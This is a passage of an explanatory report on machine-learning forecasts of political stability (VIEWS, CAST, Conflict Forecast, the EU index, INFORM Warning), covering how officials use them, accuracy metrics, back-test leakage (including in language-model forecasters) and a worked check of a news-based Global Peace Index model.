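# Using machine-learning forecasts of political stability in policy: what a model tested only on past data can and cannot tell a decision-maker

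## What stability forecasts are and what officials are meant to do with them

A stability forecast is a statistical model's estimate of how likely a country is to see political violence or unrest in a stated future period, or of how much violence to expect. Foreign ministries, EU institutions, UN agencies and aid organisations consult these forecasts when deciding which countries need a closer look. Most models now in use rely on machine learning. A program searches old records for patterns that came before violence, then applies those patterns to the latest data. Officials usually see the result as a number, a rank in a list or a colour on a map.

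To interpret that number, the official has to know the model's inputs, how the model works, what outcome it predicts and how far ahead. *CAST methodology* covers all four for the Conflict Alert System (CAST), which is run by ACLED, an organisation that records individual events of political violence and protest worldwide. The inputs are mostly ACLED's own counts of recent violence in a province and its neighbours, together with population, infant mortality and measures of political institutions. The model is a long series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it. It predicts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in each of the next six four-week periods. CAST also gives a high and a low figure around each estimate. ACLED derives these by simulating forecasts for earlier periods and measuring their errors, so the range is reliable only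 if future errors resemble past ones.

The outcome is the easiest of these to overlook. Each system defines the instability event it tries to predict, and the definitions differ a good deal. CAST uses protests and riots only as inputs, so even a perfect CAST forecast would not have contained Nepal's "Gen Z" protests of September 2025. After those protests, Nepal's score worsened more than any other country's in the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026). The Global Peace Index (GPI) is a yearly score from 1 (most peaceful) to 5 for 163 countries, based on 23 indicators. Similarly, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), an academic register of organised violence, classifies fighting between drug cartels, as in Mexico, as non-state conflict. That category had about 14,500 deaths in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), and a forecast of deaths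 in conflicts that involve a government leaves all of them out.

### Present and future, old wars and new ones

A forecast estimates a future period, while a nowcast estimates the present or recent past before the official figure is out. People need nowcasts because counting takes time. For *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026) downloaded ACLED's data every Sunday for eleven months and noted when each African event first appeared. For the week of 17 June 2024, the data held 445 events on 30 June and 870 by late December, so the June count was only about half the later total. Nowcasting uses the pattern of earlier revisions to estimate the full count from a partial one, as epidemiologists did with Covid-19 cases.

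A model's success at nowcasting is weak evidence that it can forecast. A nowcast estimates events that have already happened and could in principle be counted, whereas the outcome a forecast predicts may depend on a coup or ceasefire that nobody has planned yet.

It is much easier to predict that a war will continue than that one will start. The Water, Peace and Security partnership runs a tool for Africa and parts of Asia that predicts whether a region will see at least ten deaths from organised violence in the next twelve months. On past data, the model predicted more than nine in ten of the conflicts already under way, and under 1% of its warnings about them were false. It predicted six in ten emerging conflicts, and around 80% of those warnings were false. The partnership's overall figure, 86% of future conflicts predicted, combines the two groups and is high because most of the conflicts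 in the test were already under way.

Other forecasting tools have the same imbalance. *The Power and Limits of Data for Peace* (Bressan, 2024), a study of the EU's warning system, points out that recent violence tends to be the strongest predictor of future violence, so countries already at war, such as Yemen, rank highest in the EU's system. Officials already know that Yemen is at war. They need warning of an onset, the start of violence in a country that was free of it, but the models are weakest at predicting onsets. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) reports the same view from an EU workshop of researchers and officials, that prediction works best where there is already instability and poorly in societies that have been peaceful.

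### How late the official figures come

Machine-made scores appeal to officials partly because they arrive before the figures officials would otherwise use. The Institute for Economics & Peace released the 2026 Global Peace Index on 9 June 2026. Its figures for conflict deaths cover the calendar year 2025, and its measure of a country's involvement in foreign conflicts covers 2020 to 2024. Some judgements by country analysts, such as those on relations with neighbouring states, run to March 2026. The index therefore captures only part of the 2026 war in Iran, although it came out while governments were still dealing with the consequences.

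UCDP's yearly figures come out on a similar schedule. Uppsala University announced the 2025 figures on the same day in June 2026, so a death in January 2025 took about seventeen months to enter the published annual total. For users who cannot wait, UCDP also issues monthly "candidate" data. Högbladh (2026), in *UCDP Candidate Events Dataset Codebook*, explains that staff extract these data on the 20th of every month and relax some of the usual criteria to do so. They include events that probably belong in the final dataset and flag the doubtful ones, for instance where the death toll or the identity of the attackers is unclear. UCDP later removes some of these events and adds others, so the recorded outcome that a model is meant to predict can change after it is first published.

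ACLED is much quicker. According to ACLED's *Use & Access*, it uploads events from the week ending the previous Friday on Monday or Tuesday, depending on the region, and updates CAST on Wednesday. Every account can access CAST and regional totals, but users at the research level get individual events only after a twelve-month delay, as what ACLED calls latent data.

Weekly releases are also incomplete. Razakason and colleagues found that more than half of African events entered the data within two weeks and about 84% within twenty weeks. Events with many deaths appeared sooner. Events in countries with restrictive politics and media tended to appear later, which is a problem because officials have few other sources on those countries.

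### The systems now running

VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, is a joint project of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. Each month it forecasts deaths in state-based conflict, where at least one side is a government, for one to 36 months ahead, according to PRIO's *VIEWS*. Late in 2025, ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (2025) reported its central estimates for 2026, including 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine and 4,300 in Sudan. Both were well below the deaths already recorded for 2025, and the team acknowledged that its forecasts tend to be too low. The intended users are governments, the UN and aid organisations. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of the project's funders, describes the system as fully operational, with all its forecasts produced by rebuilt software and the British, German and Canadian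 governments among its users.

Conflict Forecast, a project of the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, estimates risks up to a year ahead in 180 countries. It forecasts two outcomes: a month with any deaths from political violence after a month with none, and a rise above five deaths per million inhabitants in a month. Its model uses millions of newspaper articles as well as UCDP's records, because news coverage can shift in countries that have no recent violence to learn from. The project's makers want to reach decision-makers who work on prevention in such countries. The project was still active in June 2026, when its lead data scientist was due to speak at the Data for Peace conference (Uppsala University, *Agenda, Monday 15 June (Stockholm)*).

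CAST forecasts the number of violent events in each of the next six four-week periods. It has the shortest time steps and the most frequent updates of the five systems, and it covers every country down to the province level. ACLED doesn't aim it at any single profession, and it suits people who follow a particular conflict from week to week. Each new set of predictions comes with accuracy figures for earlier ones.

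The EU's Global Conflict Risk Index estimates the probability of violent conflict in countries outside the EU over the next one to four years. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, produces it once a year for diplomats in the European External Action Service and their colleagues in the Commission. In January 2024, Bressan described the index as the first step of the EU's yearly warning cycle and reported that the Centre was developing a second model to produce forecasts for regions within countries, up to six months ahead. At the March 2025 workshop, the two institutions still presented identifying countries at risk as one of the two main elements of their work, and the proceedings by Schvitz and colleagues give a contact address in the index's name.

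The newest system is INFORM Warning, which the UN Development Programme (UNDP) scheduled for official launch on 15 June 2026 in Stockholm. UNDP has coordinated the INFORM partnership since January 2026, according to the Joint Research Centre. The user guide by Poljansek, Thow and colleagues (2026) describes warning levels for crisis risk over the next one to twelve months, which combine existing forecasts and recent trends in conflict, natural hazards and social vulnerability. The system does not predict any single instability event. The Joint Research Centre's pre-launch description, *INFORM Warning*, places it between an older index of long-term risk and another that measures crises once they have begun. UNDP's *Getting ahead of the crisis curve* (2026) presents it as material for organisations' own planning and budgeting, not as a replacement for their warning systems. Because INFORM Warning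 combines forecasts from elsewhere, an official who finds that it agrees with another system should check whether that system is one of its sources before treating the agreement as confirmation.

### What the scores are for

Stability forecasts are most commonly used to make watch lists. In the EU's version, as Bressan describes it, officials add intelligence reports and regional expertise to the model's yearly ranking, since the model cannot account for very recent events. Senior managers then receive a list of 20 countries and pick ten as priorities for prevention. They also weigh the EU's interests and its leverage in each country, so a high score only gets a country considered.

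Scores can also help analysts choose which cases to examine. The Water, Peace and Security partnership compares its twelve-month forecast to an initial medical screening, because the model flags every worrying case, including many that turn out to be false alarms, and people then examine them. This is a sensible way to use a model that gives many false warnings, provided that someone has time to examine the flagged cases.

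A more demanding use is to put money and staff in place before a crisis, which aid agencies call anticipatory action. Start Network's *User Guidance Package* (2023) shows the network's member agencies how to use conflict forecasts when they apply to its emergency fund ahead of violence, and lists more than 50 relevant tools and data sources. Poljansek and colleagues include contingency planning and the choice of countries for funding among the purposes of INFORM Warning. The forecast's horizon has to fit the action. A youth employment programme takes years to have any effect, so a one-to-four-year risk estimate might help in planning one, but a forecast for the next four weeks would not. Bressan credits the EU with matching horizon to action well, and observes that organisations often build a data team before deciding what action its models should inform.

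A trigger goes further by removing case-by-case judgement. When the forecast reaches a score agreed in advance, a named action or payment follows. PRIO has a contract with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to develop a conflict index for a financing mechanism of this kind, which would release money early to prevent food crises. The work was still in progress in February 2026. PRIO treats it as a notable exception because governments and agencies rarely say what part the forecasts play in their decisions. Whether officials use the forecasts as intended is a separate question.

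Mediation is the least automatic use of forecasts. A warning may prompt diplomats to start talks or help a mediator prepare for them. In December 2024 the VIEWS team held a workshop on its forecasts for a Finnish peace foundation and the office of the UN envoy for Yemen.

### Counting the hits and the errors

All of these uses depend on how often the warnings are right. Suppose, for example, that 100 countries are at peace in January and that violence begins in five of them during the year. The base rate, which is the share of cases in which the event happens, is 5%. Suppose a model issued 15 warnings in January, with the same error rates as the Water, Peace and Security tool had for emerging conflicts.

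| | Violence began | No violence began | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model warned | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Model did not warn | 2 | 83 | 85 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The 12 warnings that were not followed by violence are false alarms, and the two outbreaks that came without a warning are misses. Precision is the share of warnings followed by an event: 3 of 15, or 20%. Recall is the share of events that had a warning: 3 of 5, or 60%. The model got 86% of all countries right, but that figure is nearly useless as a measure, because a rule that never issued a warning would have got 95% right. The warnings are still informative, since violence began in one in five of the countries with a warning and in about one in 40 of the others.

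A model's precision usually falls as its recall rises. If its makers lower the score that triggers a warning, the model will catch more outbreaks but also raise more false alarms. Where they set that score reflects which error they consider worse, and officials who use the warnings rely on that judgment. Bressan reports that the EU models' developers preferred false alarms to underestimating the risk.

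A table like this one can come from either a back-test or a live test. In a back-test, the model's makers use it to forecast past periods whose outcomes they already know. The Water, Peace and Security partnership's figures come from a back-test, in which it fitted the long-term model to data from 2004 to 2016 and assessed it on the first half of 2018. In a live test, the makers publish the forecast before the outcome and compare the two afterwards. The VIEWS estimates for 2026 allow a live test because they were public before the year began, but if UCDP keeps to its usual calendar, the vetted death counts needed to check them will not appear until the middle of 2027.

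## Checking how the model was tested on past data

A supplier of a stability forecast will usually support it with a back-test, a test on past data, because the period being forecast hasn't happened yet. Back-tests take little effort to run but are easy to get wrong, and the mistakes usually make the model look better than it is. An official can catch many of these mistakes without programming by comparing the supplier's test with what a sound test requires.

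### A sound back-test, step by step

Before building a model, its makers should specify the event it will predict, the threshold for counting that event, and the dataset that will decide whether it happened. Datasets can differ widely. *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* (Murphy, Sharpe and Huang, 2024) reports that for Mexico in 2021, ACLED counted 6,739 civilian deaths and UCDP counted 28, because ACLED includes killings by unnamed armed groups and UCDP does not. A model that predicted one of these figures perfectly would be far off when tested against the other.

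The remaining steps can be seen in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021), a study that forecasts the onset of revolutionary wars, ethnic wars, mass killings and coups or similar collapses of a regime. For a reference year such as 1990, the researchers train the model on the previous 25 years, 1965 to 1989, and estimate each country's risk for 1991. The data stop at 1989 because a forecaster working in 1990 would not yet have full-year figures for 1990. The researchers then repeat the process for other reference years, shifting the 25-year window and retraining the model each time. They chose the model's inputs on one set of reference years and tested it on a separate set.

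The main advantage of a rolling test is that it checks the model on several different years, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky year. VIEWS used a rolling test in its latest prediction challenge. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes how 13 teams forecast deaths for each calendar year from 2018 to 2023, using data only up to October of the year before. A January forecast therefore could not use figures from the preceding November or December.

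The last step is to compare the forecasts with a benchmark, which is a very simple forecasting rule. Models often do worse in this comparison than hoped. In an earlier VIEWS competition, where teams predicted changes in the number of deaths, a rule that always predicted no change beat most of the models on common measures.

A fair comparison also requires testing the model and the benchmark under the same conditions. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) tests a new model on four six-month windows in 2022 and 2023, using only earlier data each time, and compares it with VIEWS, an existing forecasting system. The schedule is sound, but the VIEWS forecasts were made live by a system tuned for horizons of up to 36 months, while the new model was developed in hindsight and tested only six months ahead. Any advantage over VIEWS could partly reflect these differences.

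### Why shuffling the years fails

Much of machine learning uses a different test, called random cross-validation. The model's makers shuffle all their records and divide them into, say, ten parts. They train the model on nine parts, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on each part. This works well when the records are unrelated, like photographs of different objects.

Consecutive years in the same country are often similar. Suppose country-years are split at random into ten parts, with one part held out for testing. If Syria in 2013 lands in the test part, Syria in 2012 and Syria in 2014 each have about a nine in ten chance of landing in the training parts. All three years have nearly the same infant mortality, the same government and the same war. The model can get 2013 right by filling in between 2012 and 2014, but a forecaster working in 2012 has no data from 2014.

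Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, tested the models from a civil-war study both ways, using AUROC, a measure on which guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The best machine-learning model scored 0.82 with shuffled years, but 0.77 when it was trained on years before 1988 and tested on later ones. The best logistic regression, an older kind of formula that adds up a few weighted risk factors, fell only from 0.81 to 0.80, so it scored higher on the later years. Some of the fall in scores may be due to the different test years.

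### What the scores measure

AUROC, which many papers call AUC, measures how well a model ranks countries by risk. It compares every country where the event happened with every country where it didn't, and is the share of these pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the country with the event. Ties count as half. For example, if a model gives four countries risks of 60%, 50%, 30% and 10%, and violence begins in the countries with 60% and 30%, there are four pairs. The model ranks three correctly but puts the 30% country below the 50% one, so its AUROC is 0.75.

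A model can get a high AUROC using only information that every official already has. Suppose 20 of 100 countries are at war. Over the next year, 18 of those wars continue, two end, and two new wars start among the 80 peaceful countries. A simple model gives every country at war the same high score and every peaceful country the same low one. AUROC compares each of the 20 countries at war a year later with each of the 80 at peace, which makes 1,600 pairs. The model ranks 1,404 pairs correctly, ties on 192 and gets four wrong. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is 1,500/1,600, or 0.94. But among the 80 countries that started at peace, where officials most need a warning, its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) calls predicting new conflict in such countries the hard problem, because so few of them enter conflict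 in any given period.

AUROC can make a model look better than it is, even when the test covers only onsets. Suppose that 1,000 country-years contain 20 onsets, and that a model catches 16 of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. That fairly low error rate still produces 98 false alarms, so the model's precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, is only 14%. For this reason Baillie and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Their one-year model scores 0.108. A random ranking would score about 0.02, because onsets made up 2.0% of their country-years. The model is around five times better than chance on this measure, but most of its warnings would still be false.

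A model's good ranking of places can also hide poor predictions of timing. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), which forecasts deaths in small areas, reports that its models predict where people will die better than when. It notes the same weakness in other systems. A country desk that already knows which provinces are dangerous gains little from such a forecast unless it also shows when the danger is rising.

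The Brier score measures the accuracy of the probabilities themselves. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event and 0 for none, so lower is better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if nothing happens and 0.64 if the event occurs. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, which is far too easy a standard for rare events. If violence begins in five of 100 peaceful countries, giving every country the base rate of 5% scores 0.0475 without distinguishing between them. A model that scores 0.05 on that test is therefore slightly worse than the base-rate forecast.

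An average score can hide how well a model predicts rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate, scored so that lower is better. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin-toss questions averages about 0.125. One who has no skill on the rare events but is moderately good at the coin-toss questions gets a better average, about 0.1. Anyone who cares about onsets, which are rare, therefore needs a separate score for them. Good calibration, which means that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, is not a substitute for that score. The paper gives the example of a forecaster who assigns each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope, which is perfectly calibrated but not useful.

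When the forecast is a number, such as next month's deaths, a good model gives a spread of possible values. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far that spread lies from the actual number:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\right)^2 dx$$

Here *F(x)* is the forecast probability of at most *x* deaths, *y* is the actual number, and the term in bold is 1 once *x* reaches *y* and 0 before that. For example, a forecast might give an 80% chance of no deaths and a 20% chance of exactly 100. If nobody dies, its score is 100 × 0.2² = 4. If 100 people die, it is 100 × 0.8² = 64. These are the two earlier Brier scores multiplied by 100 deaths. A forecast of zero deaths scores 0 or 100, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast is the size of its error. If the risk is 20%, the 80/20 forecast averages 16 and the forecast of zero averages 20. Lower scores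 are better, so a model scores better here if it includes the small chance of disaster.

CRPS rises with the amount of violence, so scores from different years are not comparable. In the tests by Hegre and colleagues, a rule that predicted zero deaths everywhere scored 23 for 2019 and 121 for 2022, only because 2022 was more violent. A rule that repeated each country's deaths from the previous October did much better than the zero rule for 2019, scoring 9. For 2023 it scored 679, against 54 for the zero rule, because it carried one exceptionally deadly October forward for the whole year. A supplier who is free to choose both the year and the benchmark can therefore make almost any model look good.

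### Leakage, revised data and choosing the winner afterwards

Leakage occurs when a back-test uses information that nobody would have had at the time of the forecast. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types. Four involve failing to separate training data from test data: having no test set, cleaning both sets together, using both to select inputs, or leaving duplicates across them. A fifth is using an input that reveals the outcome, such as using blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. The other three concern the choice of test cases, which may predate the training data, be closely related to them, or be unrepresentative of the cases that matter.

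Unrepresentative test cases are a particular risk for stability forecasts because poor and violent countries have the worst data. Murphy and colleagues cite a study that could not make forecasts for a third of African countries because too much of their data was missing. The model's accuracy in the remaining two-thirds is weak evidence of how accurate it would be in the countries left out. Leakage can also be easy to miss in a monthly series if someone has interpolated between two yearly index values, because this year's months then contain part of next year's figure.

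Later revisions to the data cause a subtler problem, because a back-test may use figures that weren't available when the forecast would have been made. Given the reporting delays that Razakason and colleagues measured, a back-test run today would use the full count of African conflict events for a week in June 2024, but a model running at the end of that month would have had only about half of it. In finance, Paleka and colleagues note that Enron restated its 1998 to 2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer hold the original numbers. Saving dated copies of the data and testing on those avoids this problem. Revisions also affect the recorded outcomes used to score forecasts. The VIEWS challenge scored its test years against UCDP's final data, but planned to score its live year against the provisional candidate data, the only kind available by then. A change in a model's score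 between the test years and the live year could therefore come partly from the difference in the data.

A model may perform excellently on past data and still be unable to forecast next year because one of its inputs is no longer updated. Two well-known instability models relied on a measure of state-led discrimination that, when Baillie and colleagues wrote in 2021, had last been updated in 2009.

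Even when makers handle the data correctly, they can also break the separation between past and future by trying many versions of a model and keeping the one that did best on the test years. The test years have then become part of the training, and the chosen model's score includes some luck. *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong* shows in a series of experiments that using the same cross-validation to tune a model and to report its error seriously misstates performance.

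Even careful forecasters can be tempted to tune a model on the data used to test it. The summary of one entry in the VIEWS challenge says that the number of past months used for each country was chosen "by minimizing the CRPS in the test set" (CRPS is a measure of forecast error). If "test set" means the years on which the organisers scored the entry, its score on those years overstates its accuracy. Its forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 would not have this problem, because teams had to submit them before July 2024.

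### What happened when two researchers checked the civil-war papers

Around 2016, papers began to report that machine learning predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan collected 124 papers on the subject published between January 2016 and May 2021. Fifteen of them predicted civil war and tested the model on separate data, and 12 of those shared their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four of the 12. These four, all published in leading political science journals, were the only ones of the 12 that claimed machine learning clearly outperformed logistic regression.

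Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) compared three older logistic regressions with a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. More than 95% of the values in their test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values there at all. The researchers filled the gaps with a program that processed the training and test data together and also used the outcome column. This caused a problem because the filled-in values then depended on whether a war had broken out.

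Kapoor and Narayanan show the effect on one input, agricultural exports as a share of the economy. Peaceful and war years overlapped widely on this measure in the original training data but separated completely among the filled-in values. The error favoured the more complex model, a random forest, because it can learn that peaceful years fall within one narrow range of values. A logistic regression can only represent risk as steadily rising or steadily falling as exports increase.

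Colaresi and Mahmood, and later Wang, reused the filled-in training data. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen made a different mistake by including variables that recorded the war itself, such as other researchers' codes for the onset of civil war and estimates of how long the war lasted. The table shows the leading model of each kind before and after correction.

| Study | Measure | Machine learning, published | Machine learning, corrected | Logistic regression, published | Logistic regression, corrected |
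|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | AUROC | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | AUROC | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | Share correct | 99.0% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 97.2% |

Almost none of the advantage remained. Wang's lead of 0.01 came from a test with shuffled years and disappeared when the data were split by date. In the study by Kaufman, Kraft and Sen, a rule predicting that each country would do the same as last year scored 97.5%, as good as or better than every corrected model. Their paper had used a much weaker benchmark, a rule that always predicted peace, which scored 86.1%. The abstract also described the task as predicting the onset of civil war, but the models predicted whether a war was under way, which is easier.

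The corrected results also have limits. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a test set missing 95% of its values is a poor one, however carefully someone fills the gaps. The four studies also used yearly national data, such as income and type of government. Their failure doesn't settle whether machine learning helps with monthly event counts or newspaper text, but it does mean that anyone who claims it helps needs to provide the evidence.

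Some papers without leakage had too few civil-war onsets in their test data to compare models reliably. Blair and Sambanis reported an AUROC of 0.85 for their model, but their test data contained only 11 onsets. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95, and the model's lead over its rivals could easily have been due to chance. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty for comparisons between models. Tests with so few onsets are hard to avoid. The dataset that Baillie and colleagues used has 109 onsets in 42 years, so a test on four recent years would contain about ten.

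Finding the leakage required running the code and looking at the data. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), an earlier version of the study, reports that none of the errors was visible in the text of the papers. Two published critiques of Muchlinski and colleagues also missed the problem with the filled-in data, and the revised code that the team released in reply still contained it.

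### Language models may have seen the answers

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can introduce a kind of leakage that splitting the data by date does not prevent. They are trained on enormous collections of text, so if a supplier tests one on coups from 2023, its training data may have included reports of those coups. The risk remains when the language model only converts old news articles into scores for another model, because what it learned from later text can affect the scores.

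*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) tested GPT-4 on labeling the coming month's conflict trend in five countries, at first without giving it any documents. It chose the right label 75% of the time for Sudan and 17% for Somalia. We can't tell from either figure how well GPT-4 forecasts unless we know which months came after its training data ended.

A language model's training data may include material from after its official cutoff. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November, and it responded that it had no information. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the right date. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed a visit beforehand, but Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of a few months after the official cutoff or using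 the model's release date instead.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a test set from 2024 contains only questions that have already been settled, and one of them asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. The answer must be yes, because a no could not be certain until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test set had this flaw. Questions that researchers write from news reports after the events have a related bias, because newspapers seldom report that a coup did not happen.

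Some suppliers instruct the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with nine models and 477 questions. Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions settled before their training data ended than on later ones. The instruction removed only 48% of that gap. It removed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage. Checking the models' written reasoning didn't help much, because more than 98% of the explanations didn't mention events after the specified date, even though the scores were still inflated.

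Models that search the web can also find the outcome they are supposed to forecast. Developers usually restrict the search to pages from before the forecast date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such filters on 393 forecasting questions. On Google, at least one page contained major later information for 71% of the questions, and at least one page directly gave the answer for 41%. DuckDuckGo did worse. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile launches, the filter let through a database that its owners had kept updating through 2023. For another question, on whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, it returned a timeline running to 2025 that showed no war.

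Leaked information made the model's forecasts much more accurate. On 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer, a model using only pages without leaks had a Brier score of 0.24, hardly better than always saying 50%. With the pages that revealed the most, it scored 0.11.

Stricter filtering helps but may not be enough. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 137 of 10,000 search results (1.37%) still leaked later information after its filter. That is far below the 33% of Google pages with later information in the study by El Lahib and colleagues, even allowing for the different definitions. But a forecasting system may read dozens of results per question. If leaks were independent, 50 results would have about a 50% chance of including at least one leak.

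Other researchers try to change the model's behaviour. *TEMPO* (2026) trains a model to use only evidence from before each question's date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) breaks the model's explanation into separate claims, dates each one, and keeps only those that pass this date check. Both are more rigorous than an instruction in a prompt. But Li and colleagues found inflated scores even where the explanations showed no leaked information, which is a reason not to rely on explanations alone.

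A small amount of leakage is enough to distort a test. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model it as pulling the forecast towards the true outcome. Suppose a forecast without leakage would be 20% and the event happens, for a Brier score of 0.64. If a vague trace of the outcome in the training data pulls the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the score improves to 0.16, three-quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0. The gain is largest for events that surprised people at the time and later received heavy coverage, as many coups and invasions did.

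Zhang and Stadie also show that the usual check for contamination, comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, doesn't work by itself. They tested five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four still did significantly better on the older of these questions, which an auditor would take for contamination. This is probably because a model's background knowledge is fresher for the months just after its training ended.

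This somewhat weakens the result of Li and colleagues. They compared two models on the same questions from late 2024, and the one with the later cutoff had the better Brier score, 0.14 against 0.20. Harder questions can't explain that gap, but fresher background knowledge could. To separate leakage from background knowledge, Zhang and Stadie look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, since background knowledge should fade gradually, or compare the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the outcomes. They found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that a simple before-and-after comparison would have made suspect. A supplier's language model may therefore be free of leakage, but a before-and-after comparison is not enough to establish that.

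### Questions for the supplier

Kapoor and Narayanan have written a 21-question form in which a modeller must argue, point by point, that a test is free of leakage. An official can ask a supplier to complete it, but nobody can check the answers without the code and data. A shorter set of questions is enough for a first meeting.

| Question | Answer that should worry an official |
|---|---|
| Which event do you predict, according to whose data, and how well do you do in countries that were at peace? | "Our accuracy is 95% across all countries." |
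| For each forecast in the test, what was the latest date of any data the model had? | "We used ten-fold cross-validation." |
| Did you test on the figures as they stood at the time? | "We downloaded the latest version of the dataset." |
| When did you fill in missing values? | "First we cleaned the data, then we split it." |
| How many versions did you try, and had you seen the test results when you chose this one? | "We kept the one that performed best." |
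| What does "same as last year" score on the same test? | "We are far better than chance." |
| How many onsets did the test contain, and how wide is the margin of error? | A score to two decimal places, with no count and no range. |
| Does any part of the system use a language model, and when did its developer release it? | "Yes, but we told it to ignore anything after the forecast date." |
| May someone outside your organisation rerun the test? | "The code is confidential, but our paper explains the method." |

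## Worked check: estimating the Global Peace Index from news

An official can ask questions like these about a published study without contacting the researchers. *Understanding peace through the world news* (Voukelatou, Miliou and colleagues, EPJ Data Science, 2022) is a good example because it makes strong claims about policy and its data and code are public. It uses news reports to estimate the GPI for every month. It first appeared as a preprint, *Understanding peacefulness through the world news* (2021).

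### How the model works

The researchers wanted a cheaper, monthly version of the yearly index. They took their inputs from GDELT, a free database of events that a program extracts from English-language news and sorts into about 200 categories, such as "Conduct strike or boycott" and "Provide military aid". For each country and month, they counted the events in each category. Some categories never appear in some countries' news, so a country's model has between 25 and 141 inputs, averaging 87.

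Each of the 163 countries in the index has its own model. The model trains on a 72-month window of news counts and GPI values, then estimates the score for each of the next six months. The window then moves forward one month, and the model trains again. The first window runs from March 2008 to February 2014, and its estimates cover March to August 2014. Of the six methods the researchers tried, XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees much as CAST does, did best overall.

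This looks like the rolling test that a careful forecaster would run, since each window ends before the months it is tested on.

### The reported errors and the claims for policy

The study's main measure is the average percentage error, the typical gap between the estimate and the "true" score as a share of that score. *Measuring well-being through novel digital data* (Voukelatou, 2022), a doctoral thesis on the same models, reports a median error across countries of 1.59% for estimates one month ahead. The median was about a quarter higher at six months. The table shows the errors for three countries and the correlation between the estimates and the score, where 1 means the two move together perfectly.

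| Country | Error, 1 month | Error, 3 months | Error, 6 months | Correlation, 1 month | Correlation, 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.63% | 0.79% | 0.98% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| United States | 1.20% | 1.47% | 1.90% | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Yemen, 72-month window | 5.06% | 6.81% | 8.00% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Yemen, 36-month window | 2.65% | 3.44% | 4.17% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The researchers shortened Yemen's window because news from before its civil war was a poor guide to the war years. That was reasonable to try, but the same change didn't help much in the Democratic Republic of Congo, another country at war, so a user would have to know in advance which countries need the shorter window. The published average error for Yemen's shorter window, 4.29%, is wrong, because it is higher than all six of the errors being averaged. The correct figure is about 3.5%.

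By the researchers' own thresholds, 48 country models performed well, 89 were middling and 26 performed poorly. The correlation was negative for Cyprus, Estonia, Moldova, Mongolia and Romania, so the estimates tended to fall when the score rose. Voukelatou adds the Central African Republic to this list, a country where an early warning would matter a great deal. The detailed analysis in the journal article concentrates on countries whose models did well.

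The claims for policy are much broader. Voukelatou and colleagues write that frequent estimates "could flag conflict or war spots months in advance" and help the UN organise early interventions. They also suggest that a monthly system could help decide where to place peacekeepers. The thesis describes an online dashboard built for policymakers, but leaves whether they find it useful to future research.

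### Straight lines between yearly scores

A monthly model needs monthly values to learn from, and the GPI has only one value a year. The researchers assigned each yearly score to March and drew a straight line from one March to the next. In this way 13 published scores became 145 monthly values. If *G* is the published score for a year *Y*, the value *m* months after that year's March is:

$$L_m = G_Y + \frac{m}{12}\,(G_{Y+1} - G_Y)$$

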